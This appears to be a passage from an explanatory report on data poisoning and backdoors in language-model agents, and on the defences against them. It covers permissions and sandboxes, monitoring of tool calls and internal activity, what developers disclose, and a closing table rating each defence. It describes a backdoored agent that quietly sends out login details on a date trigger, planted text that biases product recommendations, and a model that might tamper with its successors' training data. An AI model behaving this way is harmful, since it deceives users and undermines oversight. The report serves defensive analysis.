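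Any of these could have stopped the agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment from downloading and running an attacker's program. But a coding agent often needs to install packages, and permission to use npm would also have allowed it to install the packages that Shai-Hulud infected. Confirmation can fail too, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands may not read the next one carefully. People are more likely to answer carefully if the agent asks only about the riskiest actions.

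A user can't rely on an agent's answer to reveal a problem. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that did what the user asked but also sent out login details whenever the system date was in 2026. The paper's defences therefore inspect tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run commands or use other programs.

Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers detected when test models were about to act on a backdoor, without having been shown the trigger. Given one such case and one normal case, the classifiers would pick out the backdoor case more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers had created these backdoors deliberately, and a backdoor learned in pretraining might look different internally.

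A sandbox protects the programmer's computer from insecure code while an agent works, but it doesn't protect the customers who later use the finished program. The programmer still has to test and scan the code.

These defenses do little about false beliefs. Software can block a strange command, but a chatbot that recommends Citroën over Renault is only answering the question. There is no permission to withhold, and a confirmation message would have to ask users whether the answer was true, when they were relying on the chatbot to tell them.

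A developer can test for bias by swapping names, as Graf and colleagues did, but 1,000 companies form almost 500,000 pairs, and companies are only one subject an attacker might choose. The most useful work against false beliefs has to happen before training.

### What developers disclose

Leading developers say little about how they deal with planted text. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' training and safety tests, Anthropic says it used public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic text. It mentions several cleaning and filtering methods there, including removing duplicates and classification, but doesn't say whether any of the classifiers look for poison. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

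Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" as one of several pathways to harm. But the report is about what the model itself might do, such as tampering with the data for its successors, which is a different threat from a volunteer planting text on Wikipedia.

Anthropic has been more open about research. It worked with AISI and the Alan Turing Institute on the 250-document study, and some of its staff contributed to Hu and colleagues' work on agents. Microsoft has published the method and error rates of its backdoor scanner. These publications show that both companies take poisoning seriously, but not how well their commercial models would withstand it.

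Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published how much planted text their filters miss, how much text they take from any one contributor, or the results of any searches of their released models for backdoors learned from public text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies have strong defences they keep private or have done little.

A developer that publishes its filters can help attackers evade them. In one test, Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise comments using feedback from public filters, and the comments' survival did not improve significantly. The test covered only one set of filters, so it doesn't show that publishing them is harmless. A developer could also report results without revealing its method. For example, it could add harmless test passages to its data and publish the share that its filters caught.

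The table rates the main defences against each of the three aims of poisoning. Several ratings are based on small models or a single study, and those for source weights and contributor limits are estimates.

| Defence | Nonsense on a trigger | Harmful action on a trigger | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights and contributor limits | Some help | More help, because the attack needs far more text | Some help |
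| Quality filters and rewriting | Strong against crude text | Uncertain if the text and trigger look ordinary | Weak; most claims survived rewriting |
| Searching for backdoors | Good for fixed triggers in small models | Partial | Little help without a suspected subject |
| Further clean training | Mixed | Weak in the main experiment | Mixed |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Little help | Strongest | Almost none |
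| Retraining without the planted text | Strong if the developer can find the text | Strong if the developer can find the text | Strong if the developer can find the text and its copies |
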